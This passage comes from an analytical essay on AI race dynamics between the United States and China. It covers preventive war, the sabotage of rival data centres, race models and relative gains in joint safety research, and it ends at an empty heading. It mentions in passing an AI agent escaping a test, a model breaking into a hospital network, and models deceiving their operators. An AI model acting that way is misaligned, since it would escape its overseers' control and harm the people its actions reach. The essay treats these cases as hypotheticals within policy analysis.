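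Fearon's argument is also strongest against one narrow kind of dominance, the ability to invade. A nuclear arsenal can deter an invasion, but it is hard to threaten nuclear war just because a rival's economy is growing several times faster or its agents are inside the trailing state's banks and power grid. The trailing state could therefore keep its deterrent and still expect to accept worse terms every year, the kind of peace the declining state in Fearon's model fears.

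Rendall and colleagues think the greatest danger is that the leading state loses control of the system it has built and nobody wins. A trailing state that takes this danger seriously has a stronger motive to interfere, since it would share in the disaster. But the danger also gives the leading state a selfish reason to hold back, which makes its promise to do so easier to believe.

Governments act on what they expect, even when they are wrong. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. Chinese leaders have little reason for preventive action if they doubt that the American lead will become decisive, but American officials give them a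 reason when they say that the winner takes everything.

### Sabotage and other action short of war

A government that fears a rival's breakthrough has many options less drastic than war. It can deny the rival chips, manufacturing equipment or money. It can lure away the rival's researchers, or steal its models, which narrows the gap without slowing the rival down. It can tamper with training data, hack the software that runs a data centre or cut off its electricity. It can also threaten or kill scientists. Inkstick's *The long history of assassinating nuclear scientists* reports that at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed people working on nine national nuclear programmes. It can go further and bomb a single site, hoping that the rival does not respond with a larger war.

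The leading state can take preventive action as well. American restrictions on chip sales to China slow a rival that might otherwise catch up, and the Chinese government may see them as part of an attempt to make the American lead permanent.

Such measures can be worthwhile even when war is not. Suppose a breakthrough would take 0.3 of the prize from the trailing state every year. Delaying it by one year saves that 0.3 once, which is worth 0.24 today at a δ of 0.8. An operation that achieves this delay is worth carrying out if its expected losses, including those from retaliation, are below 0.24. If it has only an even chance of success, the limit falls to 0.12. To keep delaying the breakthrough, the trailing state would also have to repeat the operation every year against a rival that was improving its defences.

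In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang build a strategy on threats of this kind, arguing that states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's summary, the United States and China might keep up cooperation by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. Neither side gains from a bid for dominance if each expects the other to wreck it. Debs and Monteiro found something similar for visible military investments, with war as the threat instead of sabotage.

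For the threat to work, a government has to notice the rival's bid before it succeeds and tell it apart from ordinary commercial development. The government also needs a way to stop the work for long enough to matter. The rival has to believe that the government would carry out the threat despite the risk of escalation. The rival must also expect to escape sabotage if it holds back, or it has no reason to hold back.

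All of these conditions are in doubt for AI. Companies routinely train frontier models for customers, and the training run that begins a rapid acceleration might look no different from the one before it. A developer can keep copies of its work in several places. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and cite differing views from Hendrycks and his co-authors, from David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled an essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

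A defender of the strategy could reply that the threat does not have to be certain. A moderate chance of losing a data centre might deter a company about to spend tens of billions of dollars on it, and a government might prefer a negotiated limit to years of attacks on its power grid. This reply is reasonable for large, visible installations but much less convincing for software improvements, which a small group can make on computers that are already running.

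Sabotage can also make a crisis more dangerous, because an attacker who has secretly broken into a rival's network may lose that access at any moment and so has a reason to use it early. In Fearon's analysis of first-strike advantages, a state might win 60 per cent of the time by striking first and 40 per cent by striking second. A peaceful deal can then hold only if the two sides' combined costs of fighting are at least the difference, 20 per cent of the prize. Cheap and deniable weapons lower those costs. States that do not want a war could still attack each other's data centres because each expects the other to strike first.

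Whether this would lead to open war is disputed. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's analysis and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists and attacks might fail to eliminate a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, citing Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack.

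The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. A conflict might also start over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The United States and China already prepare for a war there, so one could start without either deciding to attack the other's AI programme.

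### How states have responded to rivals' nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are the best available test of these arguments, because a bomb also threatens a sudden shift in power. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Many of these attacks came during wars that had started for other reasons. Examples include the Allied raids on a Norwegian heavy-water plant and the Iranian and Iraqi strikes on each other's reactors. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007 without a war already under way. In June 2025, after Fuhrmann's survey, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

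The United States did not attack the Soviet programme, although it had a monopoly on the bomb for four years and some prominent Americans were still calling for a strike in the 1950s. A strike was unlikely to succeed, because the United States had only a few dozen bombs in 1948 and did not know where many Soviet plants were. The Soviet army could also have responded by overrunning Western Europe, and the United States could not have stopped it. American intelligence thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so the test in August 1949 came as a surprise. President Eisenhower publicly dismissed preventive war in 1954, and by then a strike risked nuclear retaliation.

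The United States came closer to attacking China's nuclear programme. President Kennedy seriously considered force, and according to Fuhrmann the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. Officials held back partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe, and partly because not everyone thought a Chinese bomb would be decisive. A 1964 State Department study concluded that it would not justify action that carried great political harm or military risk. That September, President Johnson's advisers decided to accept a Chinese test rather than launch an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. The Soviet Union also considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities during the 1969 border crisis, but did not.

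Statistical evidence seems at first to contradict the idea that fear of the consequences restrained these governments. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied attacks between 1941 and 2000 on the nuclear programmes of states without nuclear weapons. They explained in Good Authority that they counted wartime strikes, surprise raids and strikes that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not appear to deter states. They were more likely to attack a country, or consider doing so, if they had fought it before, if it was highly autocratic and if its foreign policy interests differed from theirs. Other researchers later reproduced the main estimate for past conflict using the original data, but they did not test it under different assumptions.

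The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because governments may plan a strike despite the risk of retaliation and then cancel it for that reason. In his own chapter, Fuhrmann writes that the likely consequences helped to restrain the United States over China and North Korea, and that fear of condemnation was one reason India did not bomb a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s. The statistics also leave out targets that already had nuclear weapons, as both leading AI powers do. Fuhrmann finds a few plans to strike the facilities of nuclear-armed states, but the only attack he records is Iraq's missile fire at Israel's Dimona plant during the 1991 Gulf War, which missed. On this record, a deliberate Chinese or American strike on the other's data centres is unlikely, and the finding that retaliation does not deter states gives little reason to think otherwise.

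In the nuclear cases, the attacker was usually a strong state trying to stop a weaker one from catching up, as when Israel attacked Iraq. With AI, a trailing state that feared an American breakthrough would have to attack a stronger country. It would be less likely to succeed and would expect heavier retaliation, so it would have more reason to choose sabotage it could deny.

Even successful attacks may gain little time. Iraq and Syria each depended on one main reactor, so Israel had only to destroy that. In 1991 American bombers missed many of their targets in Iraq, and the United States did not know that some other facilities existed. According to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center, Israel's 1981 raid led Iraq to make a far more focused and determined effort to build a bomb, which was close to succeeding when the Gulf War interrupted it. AI has a bottleneck in the factories that make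 advanced chips, but finished chips are in many data centres and developers can copy their models. An attack that failed to stop a rival's programme would probably make the rival hide it better and give the rival a reason to reject any later offer to cooperate on safety.

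## How the size of the gap changes the care each side takes

A state that fears a rival's breakthrough can try to get there first instead of sabotaging it, and often the easiest way to speed up is to test less. Economists and political scientists have modeled such races to work out which side takes less care, and when. In some models, a large lead makes the race safer because the leading side has time to be careful. In others, the trailing side takes more risks because it is behind.

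### How much safety a lead can pay for

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), a 2013 technical report published in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

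A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a shared disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as the disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leading one is ahead by Δ. If the leading side chooses safety *s* and wins, the trailing side can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To win instead, the trailing side has to make up the gap by dropping precautions. Its safety must be just below *s* − Δ, and that is also roughly its expected payoff from winning. It will accept defeat if

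*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

So the leading side can keep its lead with a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, or with complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more. If it is any more careful, the trailing side will find it worthwhile to overtake.

If the gap is 0.2, enmity is 1 and the leading side chooses a safety level of 0.6, the trailing side could win with just under 0.4. The leading side would then go slightly below 0.6, the trailing side would cut again, and so on until the leading side was down to 0.2 and the trailing side had no precautions left to drop.

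| Gap (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Safety the leading side can afford | Safety at which the trailing side could just win | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.4 improves safety as much as widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.5. A government that wants its own developers to be careful could therefore try to make its rival less afraid of losing instead of trying to get further ahead.

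In this model, the trailing side's recklessness does no direct harm, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster and the trailing side never wins. If luck affected the outcome, the less careful side would sometimes finish first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also treats a disaster as equally bad for everyone. A government that thought it could survive an accident better than its rival would take more risks than Δ/*e* suggests.

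### Does it help to know the gap?

Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know more or less about each other. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters a lot and skimping on safety gains little. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | μ = 2, enmity 1 | μ = 1, enmity 0.5 |
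|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that does not know how its capability compares with its rival's gains little from a small cut in safety. In the first column, a cut of 0.1 raises its chance of winning by 0.05, which only just matches the extra risk of disaster, so the team stays completely safe. When both capabilities are public, a quarter of pairs differ by at least 1, and the leading side can be completely safe. The other three-quarters are closer and face an average 56 per cent chance of disaster.

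Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that learning a rival's capability can calm a race between states or intensify it. Rivals compete less when they discover that they are far apart, but cut corners when they discover that they are nearly level. Published tests of Chinese and American AI models could have either effect, depending on whether officials focus on exam scores, which are almost equal, or on long practical tasks, where the gap is wide. A leading state might want to advertise a large lead to discourage its rival from racing, but that could encourage the rival to take preventive action instead.

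### When the trailing side gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, presents a model in which the trailing state can cause a disaster. Two states gradually learn about a technology that would give the first successful user a strategic advantage. Their knowledge has three levels, and the technology is safe at the highest. Before reaching that level, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Either state might win, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster. The loser's payoff is −*e*, and both states get −1 in a disaster.

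A single decision shows why a trailing state might gamble. Suppose its rival is certain to win if it waits. If it uses its risky technology now, it wins with probability *w*, causes a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise loses as before. Gambling is better when the expected loss is smaller:

*d* + (1 − *w* − *d*)*e* < *e*, or *e*(*w* + *d*) > *d*.

If *w* is 0.15 and *d* is 0.1, the trailing state gambles when enmity is above 0.4. If it is further behind and *w* is 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.67, and if *w* is 0.01, it rises to 0.9. So a very weak state gives up unless it considers losing almost as bad as the disaster, while a more capable one gambles much more readily.

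In the full model the trailing state might also catch up, which changes how an unequal race compares with a close one. A state that catches up can replace its most powerful version with an equally effective one that it now understands better. In one of the paper's examples, each attempt carries an 11 per cent chance of disaster with the most powerful version a state can build, and a 1 per cent chance with the version one level below. A desperate trailing state runs the 11 per cent risk until it catches up, and the 1 per cent risk afterwards.

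Stafford and colleagues find three patterns, under certain conditions on the risks and the speed of progress. If enmity is low or the early technology rarely works, both states wait until it is safe. If enmity is somewhat higher and the early technology works somewhat more often, the trailing state waits while it is behind, but both states take some risk if it catches up, so a clear lead is safer than a tie. If enmity is high and the early technology works fairly well, the trailing state gambles, and a tie is safer than a lead. The leading state may then hurry too, because winning quickly would end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

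In this model, making the technology safer can raise the overall risk of disaster. When enmity is 0.3 and the most powerful version has an 18 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the trailing state prefers to wait. If that chance falls to 16 per cent, the trailing state uses it, and the overall risk rises. A leading state that shares a small safety improvement could therefore tempt a cautious rival into using something still quite dangerous. Sharing a large improvement avoids this problem. So does sharing with a rival that was going to use the technology anyway, which is why safety research is more reliably useful when enmity is high. Lower enmity never raises the risk of disaster in the model, and often reduces it.

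These results describe the safest behaviour that is stable for both states, so real rivals could do worse. The model also has only three levels of knowledge, so it can't show how many months of lead would be dangerous. But the main findings still hold with more states, without the completely safe level, or if a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

### Why a leading side might stop

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) tries to explain why. In its model, two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. Progress raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's, but pushing the frontier further also risks a disaster that ends both firms'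 profits.

A firm whose rival has stopped development will continue its own as long as the percentage gain in its profits exceeds the risk of disaster. Suppose the two firms share a market according to a standard formula in which the benefit of progress is proportional to the share the rival still holds, so that a firm with a larger lead has less to gain. If a month of progress raises profits by 4 per cent for a firm with half the market, it raises them by only 0.8 per cent for a firm with nine-tenths. The first firm would continue until the monthly risk of disaster reached 4 per cent, while the second would stop at 0.8 per cent.

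If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where a tied firm would stop, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until there is a disaster, because the first to stop would lose ground for a long time. They also race to disaster if each thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. With more trust, they may stop immediately or still race. Faster detection usually helps, but at intermediate levels of trust it can backfire, because each firm may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

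In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances steadily. Capabilities are safe as long as they stay at or below the level that safety research can handle. The leading firm can therefore slow to the pace of safety research while the other catches up, and both then continue at that pace. Whether slowing down is worthwhile for the leading firm depends on what it expects to happen after its lead is gone.

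In one numerical example, a firm has a small lead, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development. Restraint and racing are both stable. If the leading firm expects its rival to settle into the safe pace after catching up, it slows down. If it expects the rival to race forever, slowing down until the rival catches up earns it 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, while racing at once earns it 0.3448. The firm therefore races, although the gain is only 1.5 per cent.

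Hidden progress makes restraint harder. If a firm can develop a model for six months before anyone sees it, and safety research moves at half speed, a firm that secretly races gains the equivalent of a three-month lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, both firms hold back only if the delay before progress is visible is short enough. If the risk is high enough, they hold back however long the delay, because each wants to avoid the danger even if the other is cheating. When the risk is low enough, they won't hold back permanently even if they can see each other's progress immediately.

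*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion, that rivals may race no matter how large the shared disaster would be. The clearest case is a rival that is sure to go ahead anyway and would create the same danger. A state that stays out then forfeits the prize without protecting itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm can reduce the danger by holding back, so it has more reason to hold back when the danger is greater. American officials who believe that China will build superintelligence regardless of what the United States does are closer to the 2025 paper's view. Those who think the United States would get there years earlier have more reason to hold back.

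### An experiment with a simulated race

Most of the evidence about these races is mathematical. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing one other and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved a company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and paid more each round.

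Each race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, far more than anyone could earn from the rounds. But the winner could lose everything. The risk of this rose with the share of rounds in which it had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

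The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and neither came true. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent. Their attitude to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, did not predict their behaviour. But people in the 10 per cent group, added later, chose unsafe development more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. A caption in the paper reports the opposite, but the test statistics and regressions both support this direction.

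The finding in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis. When both companies had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing unsafe development by about 26 per cent (*p* = 0.048). Someone who would otherwise choose it 50 per cent of the time would choose it 43 per cent of the time. The effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out each participant's first choice (*p* = 0.113). But among people who had just played unsafe themselves, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to do it again. In the simpler regressions, which estimate one effect of race position for everyone, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play.

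The evidence that people copied their opponents is better. In the fullest regression, if a participant had just played safe, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the participant's odds of playing unsafe in the next round by about 80 per cent, enough to turn a 50 per cent chance into about 65 per cent. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

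The design also favours recklessness by the side that is behind. Only a winner, or a company that tied, could suffer the setback, so a participant who was losing badly risked nothing by playing unsafe. The setback harmed only the company that caused it, whereas in most AI race models a disaster harms everyone. The participants were individuals playing for small sums, 44 per cent of them from South Africa, and unlike national leaders they had no ministries or armed forces to consult. The experiment gives some support to the idea that one side's carelessness spreads to the other, but very little to the claim that falling behind makes a side careless.

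### Does a lead buy time?

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. The arithmetic is correct if both sides otherwise move at the same speed. With a six-month lead, the United States could stop for six months before China caught up, or it could take 12 months to make six months' progress. Either way, it gains six months for safety work and uses up its lead.

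In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a tie is the worst position, because neither side can take any precautions without falling behind. A state that uses up its whole lead before the race is over may be level with its rival at the most dangerous stage. When and how the leading side uses its extra months therefore matters.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a sense of how much time might be useful. It models three companies in the period between an AI that automates the engineering of other AIs and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. At the pace that would be best for the three together, it lasts 69 months and the risk is about 4 per cent. An American lead of six to nine months would cover less than a fifth of the 51 months that the slower pace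 adds. The model's figures rest on another group's judgements about an imagined future, so they are illustrations, not forecasts.

A short delay could still be valuable if it came at the right moment. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of the race, and each month of safety research reduces the later danger by about 8 per cent. A six-month pause just before those last three months would reduce the remaining danger by about 40 per cent, though the models already in use would pose some risk during the pause. The company would have to recognise when those months were about to begin, with no earlier case to learn from.

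A national lead gives companies time for safety work only if something makes them slow down together. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models score close to each other on most government tests, so a company that paused for six months might lose its place to another American company long before a Chinese one caught up. Gan finds that when one company slows down alone, the others slow down by less. The White House accord of September 2026, in which six American companies accepted safety audits, sets no limit on speed, so on Gan's analysis each company still has as much to gain from going faster as it did before.

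Critics also object to racing to build a lead in order to use it for safety later. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing increases the danger and makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a state would take extra risks now to gain a lead that its rival might quickly cancel out. This objection is strong against deliberately speeding up, but much weaker against a state that already has a lead and is deciding how to use it.

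The claim that a lead buys safety and the claim that it provokes recklessness depend on different assumptions:

| | A lead buys time for safety | A lead makes the trailing side reckless |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of danger** | Reaching a level of capability that nobody can yet control | Using a technology before understanding it well |
| **Who can cause a disaster** | Mainly the leading side | Either side, with what it already has |
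| **Fear of losing** | Low enough for the trailing side to accept defeat | Almost as great as the fear of disaster |
| **Trailing side's chances** | Poor even if it drops all precautions | Good enough to justify a gamble |
| **Leading side's behaviour** | It spends the lead on safety | It presses on and leaves little time to catch up |

With AI, whose care matters more can depend on the danger. Suppose an AI system becomes uncontrollable only above some level of capability that no company has reached. With a lead of six to nine months, an American company will probably get there first, so the care it takes will matter more than anything Chinese companies do. A less advanced Chinese model would have only capabilities that American models had already reached without disaster, though its developers might have tested it less.

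An army that is behind in AI could give an unreliable system control over weapons, or let it judge whether an attack is coming, even if that system is worse than the best American model. The army would be most tempted to do this if it expected defeat to be ruinous and the system worked reasonably well.

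## How joint safety work can help a rival catch up

An army that lets an unreliable AI system control weapons endangers its enemies as well as itself, so a leading state has a reason to help a rival make such a system safer. But a system that does what its operators want is also more useful to them. The rival could trust it with more tasks, which would reduce the leading state's advantage.

### Relative gains

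Suppose joint research on controlling AI agents would be worth 10 to the leading state and 14 to its rival, which has more to learn. A state that looked only at its own gain would agree. A state that worries about relative gains also compares its gain with its rival's. If the leading state subtracts *k* times the rival's gain from its own, the research is worth

10 − 14*k*.

When *k* is 0, the leading state ignores what the rival gains. When *k* is 1, it cares only about the difference between its own gain and the rival's, so it counts the research as a loss of 4. It refuses once *k* exceeds 10/14, or about 0.71.

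In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco made the standard argument for why states care when a partner gains more than they do. Scholars such as Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod thought that self-interested states could learn to cooperate if they dealt with each other repeatedly. Grieco replied that no authority protects states from one another, so a partner that gains more today may use its new strength against them later. A state may therefore turn down a deal that would bring it large gains because its partner would gain even more.

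Grieco's own formula subtracts *k* times the gap between the two gains. In the example this gives 10 − 4*k*, so the leading state refuses once *k* exceeds 2.5. The two formulas express the same rule on different scales, since a *k* of 2.5 in Grieco's version corresponds to 2.5/3.5, or 0.71, in the simpler one.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, noticed that this formula allows more cooperation than Grieco concluded. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and *k* is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, which is positive, so the state should accept the deal even though its partner gains more than twice as much. Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what would happen without a deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally benefits far more.

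That objection is important for AI because both states might suffer from the same accident. Suppose the joint research also spares each state an expected loss of 20. The leading state then gains 30 and its rival gains 34, so the leading state refuses only if *k* is above 0.88. An uneven gain matters less as the shared danger grows, unless the leading state cares only about the difference between the gains.

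### When the worry should fade

Grieco held that states worry about relative gains in every deal. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that this worry depends on the conditions states face, above all on whether a rival could turn its gains into military force.

Suppose the two states will later dispute something worth 100, and each unit by which the rival's gain exceeds the leading state's own reduces the leading state's chance of winning by *t* percentage points. The gap of 4 then lowers the leading state's expected share of the dispute by 4*t*. If *t* is above 2.5, this loss exceeds the 10 it gains from the research, and it should refuse. The threshold is the same as in Grieco's formula, but *t* reflects the military situation rather than the state's attitude. If the gains have no military use, or if war would be too destructive for either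 side to threaten, *t* is zero and the leading state should accept the research and gain its 10.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post for politics students, follows Powell in treating a state's concern about relative gains as something to explain rather than assume. It also points out that the case for repeated cooperation assumes there will be later rounds. In its example, two players who cheat each other for three rounds lose 15 each, while two who cooperate lose only 3. But if one player can eliminate the other after the first round, the promise of later benefits is worthless, and a decisive advantage in AI could have the same effect.

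Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but much less when there are more than two. Suppose a third state of similar strength takes no part in the research and gains nothing. The leading state's gain of 10 is still 4 less than its rival's, but it is 3 more than the other two states' average of 7. If the leading state refused to cooperate, it would forgo its gain relative to the third state.

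Snidal accepted that relative gains could still influence cooperation when a few states dominate. In AI, the United States and China are far enough ahead of everyone else that his argument offers little reassurance. His argument also depends on the partners keeping the benefits to themselves. A research fellowship summary published on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, disputes Snidal's conclusions for public goods, meaning benefits that nobody can be excluded from. A published safety method is a public good. If the third state can also use the method and gains 14, the leading state is again 4 behind the average.

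Mosher (2003) made a different objection, that states care about percentages. Suppose the leading state has a strength of 100 and its rival 50, a ratio of 2. If the leading state gained 10 and the rival 14, the ratio would fall to about 1.7. The leading state would have to gain 28 to keep the ratio at 2. Even if both gained 10, the ratio would fall to about 1.8. On this view, the further behind a rival is, the more a deal has to favor the leading state to preserve that state's relative position.

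But a state that is far ahead can lose some ground without much harm. Lieshout argues that large differences in strength make states less sensitive to uneven gains. A technique that saved China a month would barely matter if the American lead were five years, but it would use up a sixth of a six-month lead. The present gap is awkward for cooperation because China is far enough behind to have more to learn than the United States from most joint projects, and the American lead is so short that officials worry about every month.

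Refusing to cooperate also carries risks. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Liberman (1996) argued that a state should consider how far economic conflict makes a potential enemy more dangerous. A leading state that withholds safety methods could similarly make its rival more hostile, and could also raise the risk of an accident in the rival's laboratories. Liberman also expected relative gains to matter little after the Cold War, partly because there would be several great powers, but this prediction fits AI badly.

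### Safety methods that improve a system

Capability spillover is a gain in a system's abilities that comes as a by-product of safety work. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer has a model write several answers to the same request and asks people which they prefer. The developer trains a second model on these choices to predict how people would rate any answer, then adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

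Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it safer if the raters mark down insults and dangerous instructions, and more useful if they also reward clear answers that do what the user asked. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Developers soon made the method a standard step in building commercial chatbots.

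Spillover can speed up both states equally, or it can help the rival catch up. Suppose the leading state is six months ahead and a new technique saves any developer two months. If both states discover it together, they both move faster and the lead is still six months. If the leading state already has it and shares it, the lead falls to four. Bucknall and colleagues treat these as separate risks. A leading state may dislike even joint discovery, because it would rather be the only one to benefit. If the technique brings a dangerous capability closer for everyone, there may be a case for not developing it, even alone.

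A safety method can also help a rival without raising its models' test scores. Reliable locks on nuclear weapons can make a state more willing to keep them ready to fire. Similarly, a program that reliably caught an AI agent disobeying orders could make an army more willing to use the agent. Probably no method for making AI obey its operators can avoid this problem entirely, because obedience is also useful to operators with hostile aims.

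These arguments can overstate what a leading state would lose. Published papers described RLHF, so Chinese companies could learn it without any agreement between governments. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American safety research has no foreign co-author. A leading state should count only what the rival gains beyond what it would have learned anyway. If 9 of the 14 units in the example would have reached the rival through publications, the joint research adds only 5. The leading state has to correct its own gain in the same way, because it could do some of the research alone.

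Ordinary AI research has a longer record of shared benefits. In 1998 Microsoft set up a research laboratory in China whose first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Such ventures significantly helped the Chinese technology industry. But American companies also benefited when a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks in 2015. These let signals bypass some layers of a neural network, which made much deeper networks practical to train. Nobody has shown which country gained more, and an official trying to estimate *k* and the two gains for a new project would have even less evidence.

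### Four risks in four areas of work

Governments and universities already screen joint research. Academics check whether a foreign partner is on a sanctions list and whether the work has an obvious military use, and companies have to report certain foreign investments. Bucknall and colleagues found that few of these checks consider the technical details of a particular technology. They proposed examining four risks: joint work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage.

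They then rated four areas of safety work against these risks. The examples in the table are theirs, but each rating applies to a whole area.

| Area | Example | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Reveals other secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification research** | Confirming how much computation a developer used | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
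| **Shared protocols** | A common definition of an AI incident | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Infrastructure** | A shared computing cluster for safety research | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Evaluations** | Tests for biological-weapons knowledge | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the kind of joint safety work least likely to help a rival catch up, because they usually contain only what both sides already know. To agree on a protocol for reporting AI incidents, for example, two governments would have to decide whether an agent's escape from a test counts if it does no damage, how serious the harm must be before they report it, and who receives the report. They can settle these questions without discussing how any model works. Actual reports would be more sensitive. If a government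 disclosed that an unreleased model had broken into a hospital's network, its rival would learn that the model existed and something about what it could do.

Research on verification, which means checking whether a party does what it has agreed to do, is also well suited to cooperation between rivals because it usually confirms a claim about a system without improving it. The main dangers are that partners reveal details of their hardware, or that one of them hides a flaw in the method and later uses it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification methods in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

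Sharing infrastructure is riskier because it has so many uses. Researchers could use a shared cluster to study how models deceive their operators, but a partner could use the same chips to develop something harmful. A partner could also tamper with the cluster's software. However, a major advance is harder to hide on a shared machine, so one partner is less likely to get far ahead unnoticed.

Evaluations of whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon can themselves be sensitive. They need questions that separate real expertise from textbook knowledge. The specialists who write those questions know which steps amateurs usually fail at, and a good set of questions and answers could reveal those steps. It could also help a weapons programme measure its own model's progress.

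Testers also need ways to get the best performance out of a model, since a poor result might only mean that they prompted it badly. Developers can use these methods too. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now include that instruction in their reasoning models. A leading state that shared its best testing methods might therefore help its rival get more out of the models it already has.

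Other evaluations reveal much less. Rivals could test how often models produce false or biased statements, or how well they work in different languages, without involving weapons specialists. Early trials suggest that testers can also run an evaluation in a secure computing environment that keeps the questions private.

### How far to trust the ranking

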